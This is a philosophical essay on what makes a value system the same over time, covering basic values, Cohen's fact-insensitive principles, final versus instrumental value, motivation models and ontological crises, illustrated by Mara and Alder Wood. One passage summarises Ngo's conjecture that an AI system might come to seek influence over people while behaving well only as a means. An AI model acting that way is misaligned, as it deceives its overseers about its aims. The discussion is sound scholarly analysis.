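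Martha Nussbaum and Sen, in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions* (1987), discuss what economic development does to traditional values, and they describe such changes in a way that fits ordinary speech better. If new technology makes it hard to live by free, unroutined work, people who prize spontaneity lose something they value, but their values stay the same. Nussbaum and Sen call this "object failure". If people stop valuing that kind of spontaneity, Nussbaum and Sen call it "value rejection", even when new facts give people good reasons for the change. The owl's departure and Mara's response to the record both begin with a change in factual belief, but in these terms the first is an object failure and the second may be a value rejection.

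A defender of the test could say that Mara always held, and still holds, that people should keep Alder Wood *if* nobody has ever cut it down. That reply makes it much easier, perhaps too easy, for a judgment to be basic.

The test also assumes that we can separate factual assumptions from values. Putnam denies that we always can. He argues that words such as "barbarous" and "courageous" describe and evaluate at once, and that we can't split their meanings into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The young Sen took the descriptive part of "barbarous" to be something like "has features usually associated with barbarity". But someone can say without contradiction that capital punishment is barbarous and that most people fail to see this. "Unspoilt" may be a word of this kind. If Mara stops thinking of the wood as unspoilt, it is hard to say whether she has changed her mind about a fact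 or a value. B avoids the difficulty by mentioning only felling, but Mara may never have thought about the wood in such neutral terms.

### Cohen's argument that the chain must end

None of this shows that Mara has any basic values at all. The philosopher John Dewey, as Putnam notes, denied that a rational value system needs them. G. A. Cohen, in "Facts and Principles" (2003), argues that if facts support any of a person's principles, she is committed to some principle that no fact supports. By a principle he means a general directive about what people ought to do, and by a fact any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports one. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out his three premises:

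1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which the person would still be committed to if she denied the fact.
3. If some other fact supports that further principle, we can ask for an explanation again, but the series soon ends in a principle that no fact supports.

Cohen calls a principle of the last kind fact-insensitive. Miriam Ronzoni and Laura Valentini describe his example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Someone thinks we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only if others keep promises. This fact supports her principle only because she also thinks we should help people pursue their projects. She may think that because people can be happy only if they pursue their projects, a fact that supports helping them only because she thinks we should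 promote happiness. That last principle may not rest on any fact.

Mara could give a similar series of answers. She might say that people should keep the wood because a rare owl lives in it, and that this matters because people should preserve rare species. They should preserve rare species because nobody can bring one back, and this matters because people should not destroy what nobody can replace. She could believe that people should preserve rare species whether or not any live in Alder Wood. She need not have thought any of this through. Kofman (2012) reports in *How Insensitive* that Cohen compared such a person to someone who knows that a switch turns on the light but knows nothing about electricity.

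The argument covers only general principles, and Bertram points out that it has limited interest for particularists, who deny that moral judgment consists in applying principles to cases. Some of the philosophers Kofman discusses think that "harming this baby is wrong" is a better candidate than any abstract principle for a claim that needs no support. Perhaps Mara's explanations also end with something particular, her wish to keep this wood.

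### Does the chain have to end?

Lea Ypi has objected that Cohen's thesis generates an infinite regress of principles. Cohen gives two reasons for thinking that the regress stops. First, few people would accept that someone holds infinitely many principles, each nested in the next. Second, someone whose explanation went on forever would not know why she held the principle she started with, whereas Cohen's thesis concerns people who clearly understand what they believe and why. In *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, Johannsen defends the second reason by reading Cohen as asking which of a person's beliefs explain her belief in a principle. If the regress never ended, there would be no such explanation. This is a fair reply, but it limits the argument to people who have an explanation, and many people may not have one for some of what they value.

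A series could also be circular. Suppose Mara thinks that people should keep the wood because the owl nests there, and that this matters because people should protect the owl. Suppose she also thinks that people should protect the owl because it eats the mice that gnaw the saplings, and that this matters because people should keep the wood. Premise 2 rules this out because it requires her principle about the owl to survive if she learns that the owl nests elsewhere. In this circle, learning that would remove the support for her principle about the wood, and so for her principle about the owl, which depends on it.

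Someone who thinks that our judgments support one another will probably reject premise 2. A reader of Bertram's post makes the related point that particular judgments can justify general principles, as well as the reverse. Bertram answers that Cohen can agree, because Cohen is describing the structure of a person's beliefs after she has worked them out, not how she arrives at them.

### Conditional principles

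Kofman's main objection is that fact-insensitive principles are too easy to produce. If someone holds a principle P because of a fact F, she is committed to "if F, then P", and she can still accept this conditional after she stops believing F. But the conditional only restates that F supports P, without explaining why. Kofman's example is the judgment that George ought to visit his mother in hospital. "Anyone identical to George and in his situation ought to visit his mother" would hold even if George did not exist, but it doesn't explain why he should go. A principle about what grown children owe their sick parents would help explain this, because it identifies what matters about George's situation.

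Cohen could answer that his premises ask for an explanation, so a bare conditional does not qualify, and that "help people to pursue their projects" does explain why promises matter. Kofman thinks this works only up to a point, because plausible principles need many exceptions. For instance, a promise loses some or all of its force if someone obtained it by threats or deceit, or if keeping it would do serious harm. A fact-insensitive principle that includes every exception just repeats the same list of facts after the word "if", and one that leaves them out is a platitude. When a bare conditional is the best we can find, either premise 2 is false, because the conditional explains nothing, or Cohen's conclusion is true but uninformative.

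The consequences are worse for Sen's test. Whatever Mara comes to believe about the owl, she can still think that she should fund the wood if the owl is there and the meadow if it isn't. We could write a conditional like this for every possible combination of facts, and all of them would be basic by Sen's definition. Together they would amount to her ranking of possible worlds in Jeffrey's model. If each one were essential, she would have a new value system whenever she ranked two remote possibilities differently, one of the extremes we have already rejected. So we need a way to decide which judgments to test, and changing Mara's beliefs does not provide one.

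A fact can be a reason for holding a principle, or it can be part of the principle, as a condition for applying it. The political philosopher John Rawls, Cohen's main target, held that we must justify conceptions of justice by "the conditions of our life as we know it". Kofman suggests that Rawls could meet Cohen's demand by rewriting his principles in the form "if conditions are like this, distribute goods like that". He reports that Thomas Pogge calls this "internalising" the context in which a principle applies. Cohen held that such circumstances affect whether people can apply a principle of justice, but not its content. Kofman, who says that Pogge agrees with him, blames this distinction for most of the confusion about Cohen's thesis.

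The distinction can affect what Mara does. If she thinks people should keep any wood that nobody has felled, the record of 1740 shows only that her principle does not apply to Alder Wood, and she will go on protecting other woods. If B was her reason for caring about Alder Wood in particular, she may have no interest in the others. Asking her about other woods therefore helps to show which role B plays. We could describe her attachment to Alder Wood as a principle that covers only one wood, but that would be as unhelpful as the principle about people identical to George.

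### Ending in a method

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the series ends in something no fact supports, but deny that this has to be a principle about how to act. They defend constructivism, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them, not because they match independent moral facts. In Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. These people still know general facts about human life, so Cohen concludes that the principles they choose can't be fundamental.

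Ronzoni and Valentini reply that the fundamental principle may be methodological, a principle about how to choose principles. Their version ends with the principle that nobody should theorise from assumptions beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. Since there is no compelling proof for or against independent moral facts, they conclude that moral principles should not rely on them and that a procedure is the best alternative.

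Cohen objected that Rawls's procedure depends on regarding people as free and equal, which is already a substantive moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that equality, as they use it, is only a requirement of justification. If nobody can show that she has better access to the truth than others, a rule such as "ask Rex" gives the others no reason to accept Rex's decisions. This may not persuade everyone, since a dictator might admit that he can't justify his power to his subjects and still see nothing irrational in keeping it. But Ronzoni and Valentini claim only that Cohen has not ruled out a purely methodological foundation.

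People's most basic judgments can concern methods too. Suppose Mara's neighbour Ines supports whatever the village meeting decides once everyone has spoken. This year she supports the wood, and next year she may support building houses on it. Nothing she could learn about woods or houses would change her commitment to the meeting, so that commitment may well be basic, while her support for the wood is not. That seems right for Ines, but we could know her only basic value without knowing what she wants for the wood.

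### Several basic principles

If the series of explanations does end, it may end in more than one principle. Johannsen gives two arguments that Cohen's thesis supports pluralism, the view that there are several fundamental principles.

The first concerns conflict between principles. Suppose people with rare skills would work less if everyone had an equal share, so that strict equality would make everyone worse off. Nobody could fully follow both "share equally" and "promote everyone's interests". Johannsen holds that fundamental principles require people to do each of these only as far as they reasonably can. Facts about what is feasible and how burdensome it would be limit how far people should put a principle into practice, but do not change the principle itself. Two fundamental principles can therefore favor different actions without contradicting each other.

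The second concerns imaginary cases. If someone fears that maximising happiness might one day require slavery, a utilitarian can reassure them by showing that it never would. This does not answer someone who thinks that extra happiness would be a bad reason for slavery even if slavery produced it. Because a fact-insensitive principle does not depend on how the world is, its defenders can't dismiss such a case as unrealistic. Johannsen suspects that most people would find a case like this for any single principle. People who hold several principles can say that slavery would be efficient but far too unfair. A utilitarian could instead accept the unwelcome conclusion, or add exceptions to her principle until it fits every case, though the exceptions would leave her with the sort of long list that Kofman complains about.

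Johannsen's first argument depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Suppose Mara and another donor both think that, as far as people can reasonably manage, old woods should stand and children should have libraries. Mara gives nine pounds in every ten to the wood, and the other donor gives nine in every ten to the library. They may agree on all the facts and hold the same fundamental principles, but they weigh those principles differently. So a list of someone's fundamental principles does not fully describe her value system unless it also includes her trade-offs.

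### Justifying a value system and identifying it

Cohen's claim is about justification. To use it as a test of what is essential, we would have to add that the principles that no fact supports are the ones that make someone's value system the one it is. Cohen's argument does not show this, and there is reason to doubt it.

Suppose Mara and the developer both ultimately want people's lives to go well. She thinks people need woods and he thinks they need houses, and either would change sides if the other's facts turned out to be right. On Sen's test, their disagreement is about facts, and evidence could in principle settle it. But this doesn't seem enough to show that they have the same value system, because the values that matter most to someone can be nonbasic. A nun may have organised her whole life around her belief in God. If she lost it, she might keep only a few very general principles,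 and hardly anyone would say that her values had stayed the same.

Not every basic judgment is important, either. Mara may think that gold lettering on gravestones is vulgar, whatever the facts, but she would not have a new value system if she stopped thinking so. Sen distinguishes how firmly a judgment resists new facts from how much it settles about what to do. Someone could keep a judgment through every change of factual belief and still always choose on other grounds. Sen calls a judgment compulsive if accepting it commits a person to choosing accordingly, whatever reasons there are on the other side. "This one is nicer" is usually non-compulsive, because the nicer thing may cost too much.

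Cohen's argument is more useful when combined with Gorman's idea that a thing's essential features are those that its other features do not explain. On Johannsen's reading, Cohen is looking for the beliefs that explain a person's other beliefs, so the series ends with a belief that nothing else in her outlook explains. That belief may be a good guide to what is fundamental in her reasons, though it need not match what she values for its own sake.

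### Remote circumstances

Sen's definition covers every conceivable circumstance, including some very far from anything Mara has had to think about. She may not know whether she would still want the wood kept if she learned that trees are in pain for as long as they stand. There may also be no answer, because her present values may not settle the question.

Putnam describes a woman called Theresa who is torn between an ascetic religious life and a sensual one. She would prefer one possible lover to another, but she does not rank life with either of them above or below the religious life. She is not indifferent, because she would refuse to decide by tossing a coin. She wants to make the choice herself and to have reasons for it.

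An economist put a dilemma to Putnam. If something in Theresa already determines her choice, she has a preference she has not yet discovered. If nothing in her does, outside causes will determine it, and she might as well toss the coin. Putnam doubts that everything in a person that will eventually cause a choice is already a preference. He also supposes that it is undetermined which reasons Theresa will finally give, though she would have reasons to offer for whichever life she chose.

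Mara may be in the same position about the suffering trees. She might decide that she had always loved the wood as a place where things flourish, and want it felled, or that something so old matters more than the pain of its trees. Either decision would fit how she has lived so far. If nothing about her now determines which she would make, there is no fact about whether the discovery that the trees suffer would make her give up her wish to keep the wood. In that case, unless some other discovery would make her give up the wish, it is neither basic nor nonbasic.

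Rawls had a similar worry about principles meant to hold in all possible worlds. He thought finding them "would appear to outrun human comprehension", and that a choice of principles is indeterminate unless we hold some facts fixed. Kofman objects that we have firm views about plenty of cases that never arise in our world. For example, if hate speech is offensive because people are sensitive to it, it would not be offensive in a world where nobody minded. Both points seem right, because some imaginary cases are much closer to what we already care about than others. Mara, for instance, could say at once what she would want if the owl moved to Birch Wood.

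We could therefore ask whether a judgment would survive every change of belief within some limited range. This would make Sen's test easier to use, but someone would have to choose the range, and the result may depend on that choice. For example, a wish might survive anything a historian could find in the parish records but not the discovery that trees feel pain.

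## Are the essential values the ones held for their own sake?

Mara gives to the fund because it protects Alder Wood. If the fund closed and she gave the same amount to a trust that did the same work, nobody would say her values had changed, but most people would if she stopped caring about the wood. The obvious explanation is that she values the wood for its own sake and the fund only as a means. So perhaps an agent's final values are essential to its value system and its instrumental values are incidental.

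This proposal deals well with the nun who loses her faith. Her devotion isn't a basic value judgment, but it is a final value, because she isn't devoted to God as a means to anything else, so losing it does change her value system. The proposal also fits Gorman's idea that essential features explain the others, since Mara's concern for the wood explains her support for the fund, and not the reverse. But it is hard to say which of her values are final, and what to do when a value becomes final or stops being final.

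### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers have often called final value "intrinsic value", which suggests that if we value a thing for its own sake, we must value it for what it is like in itself. Korsgaard (1983) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that this confuses two distinctions. One is between final and instrumental goods, which concerns how we value things. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. A good could therefore be both final and extrinsic.

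Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept out more cold, so they don't want it only as a means to warmth. But if people never felt the cold, nobody would want coats at all. Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) makes a similar case with the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen has served its purpose, someone might reasonably want it to survive for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. An identical pen from the same shop would not matter in the same way.

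Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An objector might say that people value the dress only as a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that a desire for connection may explain how someone came to value the dress, but this doesn't imply that the person values it as something useful. According to Bradford, the dominant view is that final value can rest on extrinsic properties.

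Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think Korsgaard's use of "source" of value is ambiguous. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but moves are legal or illegal at all because of the players' conventions. Similarly, the wood may matter to Mara only because she cares about it, but when she explains why she protects it, she talks about the wood, not her caring. The same goes for D, her childhood beside the wood, unless she wants to keep whichever wood she grew up beside.

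### What Mara values the wood for

B, Mara's belief that nobody has ever felled Alder Wood, is about the wood's history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use a closely parallel example from John O'Neill, in which people value a wilderness because no human has touched it. They would still value it even if they could never visit it, so they don't value it only as a place to go. Mara can likewise value Alder Wood for its own sake because, she believes, nobody has felled it. If the record of 1740 ends her concern for the wood, she has lost a final value, and on this proposal her value system has changed. Final values can depend on factual beliefs just as much as instrumental values do.

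This also shows that C, her wish to keep this wood and not merely one like it, is harder to test than it seemed. A newly planted replica would lack the wood's history, so refusing it would show only that she cares about history. A better test is to offer her another wood that is just as old and untouched. If she would let Alder Wood go to save a slightly larger wood of this kind, she values untouched woods in general, and C was never quite true of her. Matthes's *Engaging with the Past* questions the common assumption that things we value for their history are irreplaceable. Rarity may explain some of that assumption's appeal. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, each of Napoleon's hats may be worth much less if many survive.

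Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that any of these things has final value. By Kagan's own account, the pen has final value because it had instrumental value, and it had instrumental value because the end of slavery was good. If "because" carries over from one step to the next, the pen's value derives from the value of something else. Tucker argues that none of the main accounts of final value allows this. In his view, the dress also lacks final value, because it would not have the same value if Diana had been a villain. He classes the value of all three as sentimental.

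If Mara loves the wood because she was happy there as a child, Tucker would presumably call its value to her sentimental. But she doesn't treat the wood like the fund, which she would replace without regret. Attachments to particular places and keepsakes are a large part of what people care about, and it would be strange to call them all incidental because their value derives from something else. So when deciding what is essential, it seems better to count as final whatever an agent doesn't value merely as a means.

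The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that we can value a memento non-instrumentally without its being our ultimate concern, meaning the thing on whose behalf we act. Someone may treasure her grandfather's watch, and not as a means to anything, although her ultimate concern is her grandfather. If only ultimate concerns were essential, she could lose all feeling for the watch and keep the same value system. That might be right if she began to treasure his letters instead, but if she threw out everything that reminded her of him, we would start to wonder whether she still cared about him.

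Another way to resist these examples is to assign the value to a state of affairs, such as *an untouched Alder Wood exists*. The wood's history is then part of the valuable thing, so the value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this reverses the explanation, since the wood's existence matters only because the wood itself does. It is also unclear whether the valuable state is that the wood exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. The choice makes a practical difference, since if Mara cares only about wilful destruction, she has no reason to pay for a firebreak against lightning.

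They suspect that states appeal partly because we prefer one state to another, and valuing something is thought to mean preferring it. But people also respond to what they value by cherishing, protecting or respecting it. Mara could rank every possible state of the county's woods exactly like an official who wants the highest possible total, and still be attached to one wood in a way he is not.

### Conditions that let a reason count

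The usefulness of Korsgaard's coat seems to be a condition that has to hold before the fur and the cut can count, and not exactly what people love about the coat. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy separates a feature that favours something from a condition that enables the feature to do so. If I promised to help you move house, my promise favours helping. The promise counts only if nobody forced it out of me, but the absence of force is not a second reason to help. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote him making the same distinction about value, between the features that a thing's value results from and other features that affect whether those features can produce it.

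B could play either role. Mara may value Alder Wood for being untouched, or she may value it for its age and think that age counts only in a wood that nobody has felled. In the second case, she would not list "untouched" among the things she loves about the wood, but she would still lose interest if she read the record of 1740.

Enabling conditions are too numerous to all be essential to a value, even though the value cannot do without them. Mara's love of the wood may depend on trees not feeling pain, on the wood not being a painted film set, and on countless other things she has never thought about. As in Fine's example of Socrates and his set, something can be necessary to a value without being part of what the value is.

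However, we should not dismiss enabling conditions altogether. Suppose Mara and Ines both love old woods and would both give age as their reason, but only Mara would stop loving them if she learned that trees suffer. They seem to differ in how much the suffering of living things matters to them, which is surely a difference in values. The condition itself, that trees feel no pain, is not part of Mara's value system. But the fact that her concern for the wood depends on this condition is a fact about her priorities, and it may be as important as anything she would mention when asked what she loves about the wood.

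Not every such dependence is essential. If Mara's interest in the wood would fade after a bad bout of flu, it also depends on her health, but that dependence reflects none of her priorities. The dependences that matter are the ones her other concerns would explain.

### When means become ends, and ends become special cases

A person's instrumental values can become final ones. Money is the standard example of something good only for what it leads to, and *Value Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it. But John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who first want money for what it buys often come to want it for itself, and that the desire to have it can outgrow the desire to spend it.

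On the proposal, a miser's love of money starts out incidental and becomes essential, so at some point he acquires a new value system. That is a natural description, but Mill gave a different one. He held that people desire only happiness for its own sake, and that money had become part of the miser's happiness. The encyclopedia calls this kind of value constitutive, because the thing amounts to a good, or to part of one, rather than causing it. If Mill is right, the miser still wants happiness, and only its ingredients have changed. But "happiness" is then so broad that he could come to want almost anything without changing his values.

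Something similar could happen to Mara. She joined the fund's committee to protect the wood, and after twenty years she may care about the committee too. We could find out by asking what she would do if the wood became permanently safe. If she would close the fund, the committee is still a means for her. If she would look for another wood so that the committee could continue, it has become an end.

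*Value systematization* (Richard Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can also absorb its ends into other ends, by coming to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarians, who start with much the same intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. He also suggests that many Westerners have come to think loyalty, authority and purity matter only insofar as they prevent harm, which would explain why they are slower than others to condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless.

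Systematization trades off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals one already has. Suppose Mara comes to see Alder Wood as one instance of wild nature, and wild nature as what she cared about all along. She might still support the wood every year, and call the change a discovery about herself. But if the fund could save two wild places by selling Alder Wood, she would now agree to a sale she would once have opposed. The comparison with physics therefore makes systematization seem somewhat safer than it is. Relativity agrees almost exactly with Newton about the everyday cases that Newton got right, but a simpler value may overrule the older one in the very cases its holder cared about most. Ngo accepts that utilitarians have to "bite many bullets".

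He also describes the reverse process, value concretization, in which someone who cares about friendship in general gradually comes to care mainly about particular friends. Mara might have started by caring about untouched woods and ended by caring about this one. C would then have developed later, but it would be just as final.

Ngo is mainly concerned with future AI systems. He conjectures that a system trained to value appearing trustworthy and forming bonds with people might systematize these values into wanting influence over people. It could go on behaving well for a time, but good behaviour would have become a means instead of an end. If so, two systems could behave alike in every ordinary case while only one of them valued what its designers intended, which supports the idea that the distinction between ends and means matters. But Ngo doubts that we can sort all motives cleanly into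 final and instrumental ones, and he places many ordinary goals, such as a successful career, in between. If he is right, some of an agent's values will be neither clearly essential nor clearly incidental on this proposal.

### When two outcomes count as different

If we can't always sort values into ends and means, we could ask which features of an outcome carry its value for the agent. The answer depends on how finely we describe outcomes. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a big, a medium and a small one, but the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, he seems to rank medium above small and small above medium. But his choices are consistent if "the medium slice, leaving a bigger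 one" and "the medium slice, which was the biggest" are different outcomes.

But we could excuse any behaviour in this way. As Dietrich and List point out, if we describe each option so fully that it can occur in only one situation, we can always construct a ranking that fits the choices, but it only restates them. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit, which is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care about not being greedy, so the guest's two medium slices are different outcomes. If he took the medium slice on Tuesdays and the small one on Wednesdays, the day would give him no reason to prefer either, and we would have to call him inconsistent.

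Broome's rule works well for deciding whether someone's preferences are consistent, which is what he wanted it for. It is less suitable for finding out what someone values, because it relies on a judgment about what anyone could rationally care about. Alder Wood might survive, or an exact copy might replace it overnight. If it is rational to prefer the original, these are two outcomes under the rule, and C is part of Mara's ranking. If it is not, they are one outcome, and her preference is a mistake. But she cares about the original either way, and we don't usually say that people lack a value because we think it is foolish.

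### A stable weighing and a changeable set of motives

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) avoids this by including the features that motivate an agent in its model. An agent compares options by their properties, but only some properties motivate it at any given time. These properties make up its motivational state. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. It prefers one option to another if the weighing relation ranks the first option's motivating properties above the second's.

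Suppose Alder Wood is old and near, while Birch Wood is old and large. Mara ranks {old, near} above {old, large}, and {old, large} above {old}. This ranking stays the same throughout the table below, and only the properties that motivate her vary.

| Properties that motivate Mara | What counts about Alder Wood | What counts about Birch Wood | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, near, large | old, near | old, large | Alder Wood |
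| old, large | old | old, large | Birch Wood |
| old, near | old, near | old | Alder Wood |
| old | old | old | neither |
| none | nothing | nothing | neither |

When nearness stops motivating her, her preference reverses. She has learned nothing new about either wood, and Alder Wood is as near as ever. This differs from the owl's departure, which changed her beliefs about the wood.

Dietrich and List take the weighing relation, rather than the preference ordering, to be the stable feature that characterises an agent. If they are right, and the weighing relation is also what makes a value system the one it is, then Mara's values are the same in every row. This is plausible if she is merely distracted, for example because a leaflet full of acreages has pushed nearness out of her mind for an afternoon.

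It is much less plausible in the last row. If nothing about any wood ever moved Mara again, her weighing relation could still be intact, but only as a record of what she would prefer if she cared. A better candidate would include what Dietrich and List call the motivation function, which specifies which properties motivate an agent in which contexts. The leaflet then changes Mara's context but not her motivation function. The function changes if nearness stops moving her in situations where it used to. But their contexts can include life circumstances, as in their example of a person who stops caring about rich food after suffering from gallstones. If we count enough circumstances as part of the context, we can describe every change in what moves someone as the same function applied to a new context.

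The model also leaves open which motivational state represents what the agent really values. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he knows how tempting the wine will seem once he is inside. His weighing relation is the same inside the bar and outside it. Yet he clearly sides with the preferences he has outside, and the weighing relation doesn't explain why.

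### What would show that the weighing had changed

Mara may instead have switched to Birch Wood because she now ranks {old, large} above {old, near}, even though nearness still motivates her. In that case the weighing relation has changed. We can't tell from her choice between these two woods which explanation is right, but we could offer her two small old woods, one near and one far. If nearness no longer motivates her, she will be indifferent. If it still motivates her but counts for less than size, she will choose the near one. However, she would also be indifferent if she considered nearness and gave it no weight, so the test can't distinguish this from nearness no longer motivating her.

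One of Dietrich and List's axioms provides another check. If a new property starts to motivate an agent, her preference between two options that both lack it should stay the same. Suppose Mara becomes interested in lakes, and neither wood has one. If she then switches her preference from Alder Wood to Birch Wood, and nothing else about her motives has changed, no single weighing relation can explain her preferences both before and after. Her preferences also set a minimum number of motivating properties. Three properties that a wood either has or lacks allow only 2³ = 8 combinations, so if Mara sorted woods into nine levels of preference, at least four such properties would have to be motivating her.

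These checks assume that we know which properties motivate Mara. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of this. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates you would predict the same choice. Dietrich and List treat what makes a property motivating as a question for psychology, and mention attention, understanding, emotional response and simple awareness as possible answers. These answers could give different results for Mara, who might be aware that Alder Wood is near but feel nothing about it.

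Schwarz adds that many reasons are not properties that a person ultimately values. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but you value staying warm and dry, not the rain. If the fund hires an excellent lawyer, Mara has a reason to give it more money, but the lawyer does not belong in her weighing relation. We would still need to distinguish her ends from what she takes to be the means to them.

### The same choices for different reasons

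Dietrich and List's 2017 paper applies a similar model to moral theories. A theory specifies which properties matter in each context and how they weigh against one another, and together these determine which acts are permissible. Different specifications can produce exactly the same verdicts. Derek Parfit thought the best versions of three rival moral theories roughly agree about what to do, and compared them to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. Dietrich and List's point doesn't depend on his example, because they can prove that some different specifications produce the same verdicts.

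Suppose that at her kitchen table Mara cares about a wood's age and nearness, so she chooses Alder Wood. At the fund's office, in front of a map of the county, she cares about age and size, so she chooses Birch Wood. On this description, what matters to her varies with the context. But we can also describe her so that the same properties matter everywhere, if we count being at home and being at the office among those properties. She then ranks {old, near, at home} above {old, large, at home}, and {old, large, at the office} above {old, near, at the office}. Her choices stay the same. Dietrich and List prove that we can always do this for the theories their model covers, though we may have to include features of the context in what matters.

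Being at home may be what Dancy calls an enabling condition, one that lets nearness count for Mara, or it may be part of what she weighs. Her choices fit both descriptions, so they cannot settle whether the condition is part of what she values. Some philosophers think little is at stake when two theories agree about every act. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about why we should act, as well as how, ought to disagree.

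Choices do rule out some descriptions. If we describe the options only as slices of cake, the properties of the slices alone can't explain the polite guest's choices, so he must care about something else, such as how his slice compares with the others on offer. For Mara at the office, it would help to remind her that Alder Wood is a short walk from her door and see how she responds. If she says that she had forgotten and changes her vote, nearness mattered to her all along. If she says that nearness shouldn't count when she is deciding for the whole county, then being at the office is more than a distraction, and her choice of Birch Wood reflects something she values.

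## What remains of a value when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Suppose a biologist discovers that Alder Wood is a single plant. All its trunks grow from one ancient root system, and each trunk dies within about a century and is replaced by a new one. Suppose also that the historian's record is genuine and men did cut down every trunk in 1740. We could say that they felled the wood, or that they only pruned it, since the root survived and those trunks would have died by about 1840 anyway. "Never felled" was clear enough while Mara thought of a wood as a collection of separate trees. Now it could mean that the trunks were never all cut down, which is false, or that the plant was never killed, which is true.

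The owl's departure only corrected a supporting belief, so Mara could still describe her wish in the same words and mean the same thing. The biologist's discovery makes it unclear what those words refer to, even in C, her wish to keep this wood and not merely one like it. A gardener could plant a piece of the root in the next county, and what grew there would arguably be the same plant. If "this wood" means the plant, Mara could let developers clear the old site once the cutting was thriving, but she couldn't if it means the place. She has never had to make a choice that depended on the difference.

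An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. He imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state of the world.

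### Losing a god and losing everyday objects

Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's goals refer to everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, which contains no such objects, and the robot crashes.

The online forum LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. Her goals seem obsolete or even meaningless, and she has to rebuild her preferences to suit her new view of the world. Dai doubts that this is a severe ontological crisis, if it is one at all. Someone who divides the world into gods, herself, other people and dumb matter can keep those categories and set the number of gods to zero. A nun who loses her faith still understands the question of what God wants of her, and can answer that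 there is no God.

A small change in ontology can still do great damage to a value system. A comment on Dai's essay suggests one reason. Suppose a believer cares about God's displeasure so much that nothing else could make up for the slightest extra risk of it. Almost every choice affects that risk a little, so her other concerns hardly ever decide anything. If she stops believing, those other concerns have to guide all her choices, though they have had almost no influence until then. Another comment says that finding out something isn't real is harder to deal with than finding out it isn't fundamental, because we can still describe real things in more basic terms. On that view, the nun is worse off than Mara, because Mara's wood still exists.

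### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc offers a way to carry a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. In his model, an ontology includes a finite set of states that the agent can't observe directly. It also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each sensory signal. The two ontologies have different states but the same actions and signals.

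The agent's utility function U applies only to the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if φ assigns a new state probability 1/2 on an old state with utility 10 and 1/2 on another with utility 6, the new state has utility 8.

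To find φ, he also uses a second map that leads from the old states to the new ones. The search works as follows:

1. Translate a new state into old terms, predict the result of an action with the old model, and translate the result back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict what happens in the old one.
3. Compare the sensory signals that the two models predict for corresponding states.
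4. Add up all the mismatches and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, the translation should be exact.

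In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. The table shows the best translation from ten runs, with probabilities rounded. The last column adds a goal he does not discuss, which is to stand in the third of the four old positions.

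| New position | Old position it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | ½ |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to stand there, which is surely correct. The goal of standing in the third of four positions is harder to translate, because that position is both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the procedure picks the one next to the right end, though the agent may have wanted to be two steps from the left-hand wall. The procedure can't take this into account because it finds φ without using the utility function. Any two agents that change from the same old model to the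 same new one therefore get the same translation, whatever they care about.

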